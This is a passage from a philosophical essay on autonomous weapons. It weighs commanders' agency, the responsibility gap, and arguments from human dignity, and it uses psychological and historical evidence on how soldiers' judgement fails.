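MacIntosh (2017) writes that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into a trial. In each case we appoint a deputy whom we do not directly control, and morality and law have long had ways of dealing with deputies. A natural objection is that a soldier uses judgement in carrying out a general order and a machine does not.

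Suppose that the officer at the bridge wants to keep enemy tanks out of a town and orders the platoon to fire on any vehicle that tries to cross. An ambulance approaches, and the sergeant lets it through. On hearing this, the officer will probably say that the order was never meant to cover ambulances. The sergeant has applied the officer's reasons to a situation the officer didn't foresee, and the result is closer to what the officer wanted than if the sergeant had followed the order's wording. An autonomous gun with a target profile for heavy vehicles would have fired. In this case the rejoinder is right about the officer's own agency.

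Now suppose that the sergeant takes pity on a tank crew and lets them cross too. The sergeant has again used judgement, but this time against the officer's purpose. The more freely subordinates act on their own judgement, the less their commander controls. This makes it awkward to combine Leveringhaus's argument with the ICRC's, because the mercy that Leveringhaus values does not strengthen the commander's agency and may reduce it.

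Many subordinates have little basis for judgment. A gun crew that fires at coordinates from headquarters adds hardly more judgment than a sensor would. Unlike a sensor, the crew could refuse, but it knows almost nothing on which to base a refusal. Shany and Shereshevsky ask what morally distinguishes a soldier's decision from the decisions of the people who program and deploy a weapon, particularly if the soldier relies on a remote command centre for information. How often soldiers who could hold fire do so is a separate, empirical question.

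Machines may also one day add something. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether a future robot should refuse manifestly unlawful orders, or even immoral ones. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argued that telling whether a killing is murder requires applying concepts such as intention, rights and legitimacy, and expected this to remain well beyond computers for the foreseeable future. Language models can now apply such concepts to cases described to them in words, so Sparrow's prediction no longer looks safe, although recognising the same cases through a gun's sensors is harder.

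If engineers built a gun that recognised the ambulance and held fire, it would serve the officer's purpose just as the sergeant did. The link between the officer's reasons and the result would be equally close, even though no human had judged the case. Anyone who still preferred the sergeant would need a reason other than the officer's agency, such as that the people in the ambulance deserve to have a human being consider them.

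### Agency before the battle

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), Robillard proposes judging an autonomous weapon system as we would judge a social institution. On this view, it makes no moral difference whether decision procedures are run by software or by workers in an office building. Robillard attributes agency to humans, not the weapon, and thinks they exercised it when they designed the procedures and put them to use, rather than at the moment of firing.

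Early decisions can be better than those made in the moment. A sentry may be frightened and have two seconds to choose, while designers and commanders can take months, consult lawyers and run tests. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) builds on this by proposing that commanders write an "advance control directive" setting out what a weapon may do. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive stating what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before writing the directive, commanders would practise with the weapon in simulation. The simulation would slow down weapons that act faster than people can think, and speed up those that spend weeks doing very little, so that a person could follow the decisions.

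Medical directives are good evidence that people can exercise agency over events they will not be able to control at the time. But a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's concerns other people's lives. A doctor also reads the patient's directive and may notice that the patient never had this situation in mind. Once a weapon is active, there may be nobody in the doctor's position, so the outcome depends on whether the commander thought of the situation beforehand. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

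The office Robillard describes has a similar advantage over software. A clerk who sees that a rule is about to produce an absurd result can call a superior. Robillard could fairly answer that in many offices nobody does, and that such an office is morally no better than a machine. That seems true, but it is a criticism only of those offices.

In early decisions, as in NATO's targeting process, each person often knows only part of what matters. The programmers and commanders may together have produced a well-thought-out policy, but none of them has considered the person the weapon kills.

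*Crimes of Dispassion* compares autonomous weapons with historical episodes of systematic violence and concludes that killing with these weapons encourages people to value their targets less and degrades the moral agency of those who apply the force. This is a prediction about how people's character and habits change over time, so it could be true even if the commander of the first autonomous strike had full agency in it. Testing it requires evidence from psychology and history more than an analysis of intention.

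### The responsibility gap

If designers and commanders exercise their agency early, one would expect them to answer for what their weapons do later. But the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what some weapons do. He had in mind machines far more advanced than the Harpy, machines that would learn from experience and act on something like their own beliefs and desires. He saw no new ethical problem in weapons that merely find their way to a target without further control.

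The argument begins with the requirement that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in a just war. Sparrow considers this a minimal form of respect for the enemy, since killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. Accidents will sometimes leave nobody to blame, but it is wrong to use a weapon that typically has this result.

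Sparrow then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It may, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human had done this, it would be a war crime, so someone ought to stand trial.

The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it will make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

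The commander looks like a better candidate, but Sparrow argues that holding the commander responsible becomes less fair as the aircraft becomes more autonomous. Armies already make commanders answer for artillery shells that land off target, because whoever orders the fire accepts that risk, but a shell doesn't choose where to land. If the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the commander would, in Sparrow's view, be answering for choices that someone or something else made.

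The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine, but we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse. If engineers built such a machine, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die instead of a human soldier would bring no moral gain. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds that a useful military robot would have to understand blame and react to it appropriately. Punishment might then be a sensible way to correct a robot, but this falls short of punishment in Sparrow's sense, which requires a robot that can suffer.

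Robillard denies that there can be a responsibility gap. If the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable failure of military equipment.

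Sparrow's paper contains an answer to this dilemma in its discussion of child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Something can therefore be autonomous enough that other people do not control its actions, but not autonomous enough to be held responsible for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to stay in this intermediate position for the foreseeable future.

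In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) give the strongest denial of the gap, using the same example. They agree that partly autonomous agents can sometimes kill without anyone being fully responsible, as when two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, assuming the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they see no gap when children kill as soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings that followed. In general, it is negligent to entrust a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, even if they are nearly competent. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the learner was driving.

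This seems right about commanders who deploy weapons they know to be unreliable, but it fits reliable weapons less well. Suppose tests show that an aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers once in a million missions, far less often than human pilots do, and that one day it makes such an attack. The commander who deployed it was not negligent, since every alternative was worse.

Simpson and Müller separate responsibility from blame. Society sets a tolerance level for a bridge, which is how reliable the bridge ought to be given the costs and the risks. If engineers meet that level and a once-in-300-years flood brings the bridge down, the deaths are nobody's fault. Similarly, if it is acceptable for a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, the company is still responsible for those hallucinations, because it sells a drug it knows can cause harm, but there may be nobody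 to blame for them. They accept that autonomous weapons would create a "blameworthiness gap" of this kind, but they do not think the gap makes the weapons impermissible, because people already live with similar gaps in engineering and medicine.

The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people who drive over a bridge benefit from it, whereas a civilian who lives near a battlefield may get nothing from the weapon that endangers them and has not agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller recognise this, and for them the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. That question is reasonable, but it has little to do with anyone's agency.

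Leveringhaus also rejects the gap, partly because commanders who deploy a weapon knowing that it may behave in ways they can't foresee choose to impose that risk. He also questions Sparrow's starting point, arguing that if a killing is permissible because the target was liable to attack, it may be permissible even when the killer can't answer for it. When no individual can answer for a killing, a state still can. After Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians, the United States paid compensation to those affected.

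In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another way to close the gap, in which people accept responsibility in advance. Those who design or deploy an autonomous weapon system do not know everything it will do, but they can go ahead in the hope that nothing terrible happens and agree to take responsibility if something does. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit" and think it is permissible only with non-lethal weapons.

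Consent helps with Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because a commander who knowingly accepted the burden has little reason to object to bearing it. But consent can't create guilt on its own. Someone who signed a promise to take the blame for tomorrow's weather would not be at fault for a storm. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility include knowledge and the ability to reasonably foresee the consequences, and a person doesn't gain either by signing. The gambit makes more sense than the promise about the weather because the commander also launches the weapon, so much of the commander's responsibility comes from the decision to take the risk.

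### Answering for a death

The ICRC's argument does not depend on whether there is a responsibility gap, because a person can be answerable for a death without having exercised agency in it. The United States answered for Bales's victims, at least financially, although it had not ordered or intended the killings. Parents pay for windows their children break. Conversely, a child soldier may aim at a particular person, have a reason for firing and be able to hold fire, yet be too young to answer for the death.

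So critics of Sparrow could be right without refuting the ICRC, because a commander who took the moral gambit and later accepted full responsibility would still never have considered the person who died.

Simpson and Müller's reply does establish some agency, because it bases commanders' responsibility on their decision to expose to attack anyone who matched the target profile. The officer who ordered the platoon to hold the bridge did something very similar, and few people would say that the officer's agency was defective. If the ICRC thinks that killing someone takes more agency than this, it needs to explain who is worse off when that additional agency is missing. It is unlikely to be the commander, who may have got exactly what they wanted, and the person killed by the weapon has a better claim to complain.

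## Does a diffuse link violate the dignity of the person attacked?

The law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, so being targeted in a lawful attack isn't in itself grounds for complaint. A complaint against an autonomous weapon system has to be about how the killing came about. Several writers think there is such a complaint, based on dignity, but they disagree about what the attacker has failed to do.

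### What does the attacker fail to do?

Heyns argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the people they attack because nobody has considered each victim as an individual. In his view, even people who may lawfully be killed have a right to dignity, which entitles each of them to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable person. A killing respects this right only if a human being has thought about whether force is really necessary in the particular case. But someone who programs or activates an autonomous weapon system decides in advance, about hypothetical situations. Heyns concludes that the weapon reduces its victims to objects that have to be destroyed.

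He compares this to a mandatory death penalty. Many people think a legislature violates the right to life if it requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria, even where the death penalty is legal. They think a judge must be free to decide that a particular defendant should live.

Heyns also argues that people facing a machine lose all hope of appealing to the enemy's humanity. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have helped him win a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns admits that most people under attack in a modern war have no real chance of meeting someone like Stigler, but he thinks the hope is worth something.

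Asaro's argument is more about the attacker's duty than the victim's rights. As the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Asaro thinks that the rules of war, unlike those of chess, need someone to interpret them. Under ICRC guidance, for example, a civilian becomes a lawful target only through an act that is meant to support one side and directly causes serious enough harm to the other side's military operations. Whether a woman carrying a box up a hill meets these conditions depends on what is in the box, whom it is for and why she is carrying it.

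Asaro's premises are that nobody may take a life without weighing the evidence and reaching an informed judgement, and that only humans can make such a judgement. Since people can't hand over a power they never had, they can't authorise a machine to kill without judgement. A machine might one day reach the right answer about the woman with the box as reliably as a soldier. But Asaro would require human review even of a system that measurably outperformed humans, so he must think a judgement matters partly because the person making it is subject to the law and can answer for the result.

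Another version comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people have a worth beyond any price because they can govern their conduct by moral principles. We must therefore treat them as ends and never merely as means. Ozlem Ulgen, an international lawyer, argues that autonomous weapons treat people as disposable objects instead of rational beings. According to Sharkey's summary, Ulgen adds that the attacker faces no physical risk while the target faces more, that the weapons weaken the duty not to harm others, that some missiles burn their victims, and that civilians live in fear.

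Most of these additions apply equally to a drone with a human pilot. Only the charge of treating people as objects concerns the link. An officer defending a bridge, whether with riflemen or robots, does not use the attackers as a means, because the defence does not depend on their being there. A Kantian who makes the charge therefore has to rely on the broader idea that treating people as ends involves recognising them as persons when deciding what to do to them.

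Sparrow tries to say what this recognition involves, starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 claim that what we intentionally do to someone, even in war, should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier who shoots at a charging enemy can meet this condition because he is responding to something the enemy is doing. A soldier who spares a civilian also meets it, by recognising the civilian's right not to be attacked. Sparrow also holds that when an autonomous weapon system picks a target, nobody decides whether that person should live or die, so the relation of respect is missing however accurate the weapon is. Sparrow asks less of soldiers than Heyns does, since a soldier can respond to a charging enemy in half a second without deliberating.

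Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in May 2026 in his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, the Pope warns that delegating decisions about force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified. He also argues that Catholics must rethink the just-war tradition because the means of warfare have changed so much. This seems closer to Asaro's view than to Heyns's, because it is about whether anyone has made the judgement that could justify the violence, and only indirectly about what the attacker owes each victim.

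Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, connects the encyclical's objection to reducing people to means with his own complaint that someone authorises the weapon, but nobody holds the death "in conscience" at the moment it happens. The timing can't be what matters, though. If a missile crew thinks hard about the people in a building before launching, the killing is hardly more disrespectful because the crew is thinking about something else when the missile arrives an hour later.

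Owuamanam also fears that rich states will use these weapons to kill poor people at no risk to themselves, as armies with Maxim guns did in Africa in the 1890s. Heyns has a similar worry. It is serious but separate from the question of a diffuse link, since a human gunner aimed and fired every Maxim gun.

### Why campaigners might put dignity first

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), think opponents of autonomous weapons should begin with dignity. Opponents usually begin by objecting that the weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers, but engineers might someday solve that problem. That objection also implies that there is nothing wrong with using the weapons where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas, although soldiers and sailors have dignity too.

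These would be good reasons to prefer the argument from dignity if it is sound. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer also expect it to appeal to the public, whose reaction to the weapons is mostly visceral. That appeal gives campaigners a reason to use the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is sound.

They consider the objection that people are just as dead whoever or whatever killed them. They answer that the difference matters to the person dying, who loses the right to recognition as a human being, and matters even more to the society that does the killing. Many voters already lose little money and few lives in modern wars. If no soldier had to live with having killed anyone, they argue, society would lose touch with humanitarian norms. This might well be true, but it is a prediction about the attackers. Using these weapons could make a society callous even if it wronged none of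 the people it killed with them.

### Is dignity too vague?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks people use the word "dignity" so broadly that it covers almost anything immoral. On his view, dignity belongs to individuals and amounts to a few basic rights: to a minimum of freedom and quality of life, to help in severe need, and not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means to someone else's ends. Autonomous weapons can violate these rights, mainly by making civilians live in dread of an attacker they can't predict, but so can remote-controlled drones. Birnbacher says that whether the weapon understands the value of life is "a matter of indifference" to victims who would otherwise face a manned bomber.

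In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, Lim (2019) rejects the argument from dignity but doesn't think Birnbacher has refuted it. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man lives contentedly without knowing that his whole life is a television programme. He never feels humiliated, but in a sense the programme's makers humiliate him. So a difference may be relevant to victims' dignity even if they wouldn't notice or care about it.

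Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, tested two theories of dignity on the ICRC's blog in 2018. According to one, dignity is a value that comes from our ability to make our own choices. Autonomous weapons destroy that ability when they kill people, but so does every other lethal weapon. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron instead understands dignity as a high rank, once reserved for nobles, that all humans now share. Someone could then say that being killed by something of lower rank is an insult, but bacteria would also violate our dignity when they kill us, which Pop finds hard to believe. She recommends leaving dignity out of the debate until people agree on what it means and state their assumptions.

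Pop's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because disrespecting someone's ability to choose is different from destroying it. If a patient dies during a risky operation, the surgeon may have ended that ability as completely as a murderer would, but without any disrespect. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay published by The Strategy Bridge, relies on a similar distinction to answer the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who called the complaint about dignity "almost bizarre" because soldiers have never had a right to a dignified death. The essay concedes that death by robot is no more horrible than other deaths, but says the concern is about the respect that moral agents owe each other. The point about bacteria can also be answered, because ordinarily nobody sends them. If a general did, we would say the general had wronged the victims, and an opponent of autonomous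 weapons can say the same about a commander who uses them.

Lim asks what humans have that could make their killings respectful, and considers emotion as a candidate. The argument would then be:

1. Anyone killed by an autonomous weapon system is killed by a combatant without emotions.
2. To be killed by a combatant without emotions is to be killed disrespectfully.
3. Killing someone disrespectfully is wrong.
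4. So killing someone with an autonomous weapon system is wrong.

The second premise rests on the idea that only someone who can feel grief or fear can grasp how serious it is to kill. Lim replies that soldiers in the heat of battle rarely have time for such feelings, that emotions also lead soldiers to shoot the wrong people, and that machines might come to have emotions. These are good objections to this version of the argument, but neither Asaro's argument nor Sparrow's depends on emotion. Lim says that much the same replies work against Sparrow's appeal to human intention, including the reply that soldiers seldom exercise it in combat. That seems wrong, because a rifleman who feels nothing still intends to shoot the person he is aiming at.

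In 2015 the philosopher Patrick Lin also raised doubts about dignity but concluded only that the idea needed more work. Lin added that using autonomous weapons that only wounded people might even be more respectful than using other weapons. In 2016 another critic, Saxton, argued that war compromises dignity whenever commanders sacrifice people for military objectives, and that a weapon's autonomy is not by itself a further violation. Saxton opposed a ban and wanted armies to keep enough human control for people to remain accountable.

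After reviewing these criticisms, Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons are against human dignity, but not uniquely so. She thinks the argument from dignity works best alongside other arguments and is not the most compelling of them, largely because people mean such different things by dignity. For example, when an international group of scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey points out that the promise left unclear what else the university would refuse to do, which might have been all military research or only research on weapons that break the law.

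Part of Sharkey's case depends on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten things that everyone needs for a life worthy of human dignity. They include a life of normal length, freedom of movement and emotional development not blighted by fear. Autonomous weapons threaten these, but so do rifles. The weapons are against dignity in this sense, but that has nothing to do with how the attacker's decision is linked to the death.

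Rosert and Sauer answer the charge that dignity is vague by pointing out that the law of war is full of vague terms, such as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". But lawyers who argue about whether a part-time fighter is a civilian still agree that a baby is one. Vagueness of that kind would not matter much for dignity, but people disagree about whether autonomous weapons violate dignity even in the central case, where an accurate weapon kills an enemy soldier.

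Sharkey is most convinced by the argument that machines can't distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack is worth the harm it will do. Rosert and Sauer wanted to rely less on this argument because engineers might build machines that can do both. Sharkey has reason to doubt the argument they prefer, but they also have reason to doubt hers, since machines have improved a great deal since 2019.

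### Shells, bombs and cruise missiles

Suppose scouts report that two hundred enemy soldiers have gathered in a wood. An artillery battery shells the wood and kills thirty of them. Nobody chose those thirty or considered whether any of them in particular had to die, and the gunners never saw them. If dignity requires a human being to consider each person before killing them, the battery violated the dignity of all thirty. But few people think that shelling enemy soldiers is wrong for this reason. It seems to follow that dignity doesn't require individual consideration, so its absence can't be what makes autonomous weapons wrong.

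An autonomous weapon might even do better than a shell by this standard. A shell kills fighters, medics and prisoners alike, but a weapon that examined each person in the wood before firing would at least respond to some facts about them.

Sparrow accepts much of this. He observes that someone who fires a cruise missile or lays a landmine rarely knows who will die either. If someone can respect people while killing them with these weapons, he sees no reason why they could not do so with an autonomous weapon system, provided that the system is only a tool. He thinks the relation of respect is clearly missing only if the robot itself does the killing, as a kind of agent between the commander and the victim. He suspects that at least some of the weapons under development would have no agency.

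Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, in a 2016 response to Sparrow, go further and call the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible but autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is consistent with what we ordinarily mean by respect.

A defender of the argument from dignity could say that the shells wrong people too. Some writers hold that war itself offends human dignity, and Leveringhaus, a critic of autonomous weapons, was willing to say that many established weapons are more troubling than people assume. Sparrow notes that the comparison may make people less comfortable with mines and long-range missiles rather than more comfortable with robots. This position is consistent, but it makes a special rule for autonomous weapons harder to justify. A commander who obeyed the rule could shell the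 wood instead, which on this view would be just as disrespectful. The best case for a special rule would then be practical, since it is easier to stop armies from adopting a new weapon than to take away one they have depended on for centuries.

Alternatively, the defender could say that the shelling differs because a human judged that attack. The battery commander didn't know the thirty soldiers, but did know that there were enemy soldiers in that wood at that time and why it was necessary to stop them. Heyns seems to have something like this in mind when he says that a human must deliberate somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily about every release of force. On this reading, somebody has to consider the attack, but not each person it kills.

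This is a more plausible standard, and most shelling and most cruise missiles meet it. But it doesn't cleanly separate autonomous weapons from other weapons. During the Vietnam War, American artillery often fired at trails and crossroads at night on the chance that enemy soldiers were using them. People chose where and when to fire every shell without knowing whether anyone was there. By contrast, a commander who had just watched two hundred soldiers enter the wood could release an autonomous weapon over it for ten minutes and would know as much about the attack as the battery commander did.

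Heyns discusses a similar case, in which an important enemy commander is in a building with several civilians and it might be lawful to flatten the building from the air. He imagines a weapon that could instead go in, find the commander and attack nobody else. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, because a human has identified the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after its release. He worries that armies would misuse such weapons in less clear cases, and says this might justify giving them up altogether, as it does with landmines. That is a sensible argument for banning weapons that target people, but it rests on the danger of misuse and doesn't show that the weapon in the building violated anyone's dignity.

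### Does sending a machine insult the enemy?

The remaining reply is that delegating the choice expresses a kind of disrespect that shelling does not. Sparrow takes this position on weapons that are merely tools. He compares it to the rule against mutilating the enemy's dead. Mutilating corpses is wrong because of the contempt it expresses, even though they feel nothing. Social conventions partly determine what counts as mutilation, but we have a duty to respect the dead whatever the conventions are. Sparrow thinks we likewise have a duty to respect our enemies, and that under present conventions sending a robot to kill them treats them like vermin.

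This would explain how an attack could be disrespectful when a robot fires the missile but not when a helicopter crew fires an identical one. The commander who releases the robot is using the whole machine to kill people, not just the missile.

If disrespect is partly conventional, opinion polls also matter more here than in most moral arguments, where they only show what people believe, because widespread revulsion helps to make the killing disrespectful. Sparrow relies on a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. Rosert and Sauer report that 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in that survey, and that 71% of Germans in a 2018 YouGov poll opposed handing control over weapons in war to AI. They do not give the sample sizes. They also cite international online polls by the Open Roboethics Initiative in 2015 and by Ipsos, which they say suggest that opposition has been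 growing.

These figures show that many people dislike the weapons, but not that they consider them an insult to the enemy. Someone might oppose them because they could malfunction or make wars more likely. Verdiesen's 2017 study is better evidence, because it kept the consequences equal. But an argument from convention depends on what people think now, and all these results date from before most people had used a chatbot. Familiarity with AI could have made people more or less willing to trust it with weapons.

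If the conventions changed, the insult would disappear, although the weapons would kill people in the same way. Sparrow admits that this makes the case against the weapons much weaker than their critics might like, but he still thinks it can support a treaty. He says that people once disagreed about chemical weapons too, and came to regard them as evil in themselves only after a long argument.

It is also unclear whose conventions count. The people under attack are supposedly the ones insulted, so their opinion should matter more than that of Americans or Germans. Brian Williams, who wrote a book about the CIA's drone campaign, argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army did much more damage. Those drones had human pilots, but people in a war zone might say the same about autonomous weapons. Sparrow replies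 that consent means little when the alternative is a greater risk of death. He is right that such a preference doesn't give anyone permission to attack, but it is evidence of which treatment these people consider worse. It would be odd for a commander to send in the army against their wishes, knowing that more of them would die, and tell them this was out of respect for their dignity.

Respect that depends on convention also seems to matter less than a life. During an epidemic, doctors might burn bodies to stop the disease from spreading, even where people regard cremation as a desecration. The doctors would have reason to regret doing this, but no reason to let the disease spread instead.

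Heyns rejects trades of this sort. He points out that torture is wrong even if it would save lives in a particular case, and that the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere biological existence. But human rights law forbids all torture, while the argument from dignity would forbid only one way of killing people whom the attacker may kill in other ways. If those other ways are less accurate, more civilians, whose lives are just as dignified, will die.

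### A contemptuous sniper and a careful commander

Premise 2 of the ICRC's argument was that respecting the dignity of the person killed requires human agency in the killing. We can test this on a killing with a close link and no respect, and on one with a diffuse link and a good deal of care.

A sniper watches an enemy sentry through a telescopic sight for several minutes. The sentry is a lawful target, and killing him will help the sniper's unit advance. But the sniper despises the sentry's people, thinks of them as animals and enjoys shooting them. The link between the sniper's decision and the sentry's death could hardly be closer, because the sniper has chosen this man and this moment, knows what will happen and could easily hold fire.

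Elsewhere, forty enemy fighters are moving along a dry riverbed to attack a village. The commander of the village's defenders has made sure there are no civilians in the riverbed, has called on the fighters to surrender and has no other way to stop them in time. The commander releases a well-tested autonomous weapon system over the riverbed for ten minutes, and it kills nine of the fighters. The commander didn't choose those nine, but thought hard about whether anyone had to die and wishes nobody had.

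Most people would probably say the sniper shows less respect for the person killed than the commander does. If so, a close link is not enough for respect, as the torturer example already suggested. The commander's case is a stronger objection to premise 2, because it suggests that respect is possible without human agency in each killing.

A defender of premise 2 could answer that respectful feelings are different from respectful treatment. The sniper has vile feelings, but the sentry still died because a human being looked at him and decided to shoot. Nobody did that for any of the nine fighters, however sorry the commander was. Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death penalty illustrates this difference. The legislators who passed the law may have agonised over it for months, but this does not give each defendant a judge who is free to decide their case.

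The comparison works because facts about a defendant could change the sentence. The defendant might have acted under threats, and a court has time to find out while the defendant is in custody and poses no threat. But enemy soldiers are lawful targets because of their role in the fighting, not because of what they individually deserve, so learning more about one of them usually doesn't change whether an attack is lawful. Heyns himself notes that decisions in war differ from those in court because wartime decisions respond to emergencies.

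Sometimes individual facts do matter. Suppose that one of the nine threw down his rifle and raised his hands in the seventh minute, and the weapon couldn't recognise this. He could rightly complain that the commander used a method of killing that couldn't take account of the surrender that should have saved him. But he would have the same complaint against gunners shelling the riverbed from behind a hill. And a weapon that reliably recognised surrender would remove his complaint without adding any human agency.

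Heyns's other legal comparison counts against premise 2. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. One ground was the dignity of the people on board. Heyns thinks the law was at fault partly because the legislature decided about a hypothetical case in advance. But the minister would have decided about an actual aircraft, knowing that its passengers would die. The link between that decision and their deaths would have been close, and the court still objected. This suggests that dignity depends more on what the attacker does to people, and why, than on how directly the attacker decides to do it. The passengers, unlike the sentry, had done nothing to make themselves targets.

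Heyns grants that some humans have no sense of the value of life, but says that machines by their nature can never have one. It is hard to see how this difference helps the sentry, since the sniper is capable of showing respect but shows none. The chance that the sniper will relent, as Stigler did, may benefit the sentry, but it doesn't give him hope, because he doesn't know the sniper is there. A fighter in the riverbed who wrongly believes that a human pilot is watching through the machine has as much hope as if he were right. The loss of hope is therefore a reason not to create a world in which everyone knows that machines do the killing, which is part of what worries Heyns, but it doesn't show that every killing by such a machine wrongs its victim.

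A more defensible version of premise 2 would say that attackers must take care that their reasons for using force apply to the people they kill, and must not ignore facts about those people that ought to stop the attack. Someone who lays a mine that kills a farmer years later fails this test, as does a commander who releases an autonomous weapon that can't recognise surrender over a busy valley for two days. But gunners who fire at a crossroads without finding out who uses it also fail, while the commander at the riverbed may pass. The lack of care wrongs the victim, and a diffuse link matters because it makes that care harder to take.

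Anyone who keeps the original premise has to explain what the sniper gave the sentry that the commander did not give the nine fighters. The natural answer is that people who choose their targets usually take some notice of whom they are killing, and that this sniper is an exception. Whether that is true depends on how soldiers behave.

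## Do human soldiers supply the judgement that the argument relies on?

Human Rights Watch imagined a mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and shouting at them to stop. It argued that a human soldier would recognise that the children were playing and their mother was afraid, while an autonomous weapon might detect only two armed people and a third person running towards it.

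In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law and security in Copenhagen, retells the story with a more realistic soldier. The soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying and recently watched a close friend die. The boys are fifteen, their guns look real, and there is fighting all around. To spare them, the recruit has to read the mother's face correctly, see that the boys are playing, work out that they are no threat and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. Heller thinks the recruit would very likely get something wrong.

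According to Heller, critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and acts on his decision. Real soldiers may be capable of all this and still not make good decisions.

### What fear and tiredness do to soldiers

Heller supports this with decades of psychological research, some of it on the quick, intuitive thinking that people rely on when they have little time. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole showed students pictures of men and asked whether each man was holding a gun. The students saw more guns when they held a gun than when they held a ball. In another experiment, American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often just after seeing the faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. The number of mistakes that operators of the Patriot air-defence system made about an aircraft depended on when they received misleading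 information about it.

Other researchers tested soldiers or police officers under strain:

| Who | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 US soldiers | Simulated combat | A quarter hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets |
| Norwegian cadets | Extreme lack of sleep | 59% would obey an order to shoot people nobody had positively identified as combatants |
| Soldiers | 49 minutes of demanding mental work | 16% more likely to shoot when they should not |
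| Experienced infantry | High anxiety | Shooting accuracy fell by 20–40% |
| Police officers | High anxiety | Wrong decisions about whether to shoot almost doubled, to nearly 20% |

Training does not seem to help much. In a simulation of naval air defence, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Reviews for the American and Canadian militaries were pessimistic about removing such biases in combat.

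This is good evidence that soldiers judge worse when exhausted or afraid, but weaker evidence that a machine would do better, because none of these experiments tested an autonomous weapon. Some of the failures also have little to do with judgement. If soldiers shoot badly, for example, an army could give them guns that correct their aim and still let them choose the targets.

Heller also describes real disasters. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, partly because the captain already believed the aircraft was hostile. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew ignored it. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that they took for a Taliban base. They thought its arches confirmed this, although arches are common on buildings in the region. In 2021 an American drone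 strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, when the military was expecting a suicide attack from a car of that make and model.

In the hospital and car cases, a large part of the mistake was an expectation that people had formed before the attack. This matters because Heller's remedy is to move human decisions earlier. He favours "meaningful human certification", a proposal by the engineer M. L. Cummings in which people choose a lawful type of target in advance and make sure that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. Planners would probably make fewer mistakes out of panic, but a well-rested planner could still believe that a certain kind of arch indicates a Taliban base. If the planner put that belief into a target profile, the weapon would repeat the mistake at every building with such an arch.

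So Heller's proposal also depends on human judgement. He just thinks people judge better before a battle than during one.

### How much judgement does the law require?

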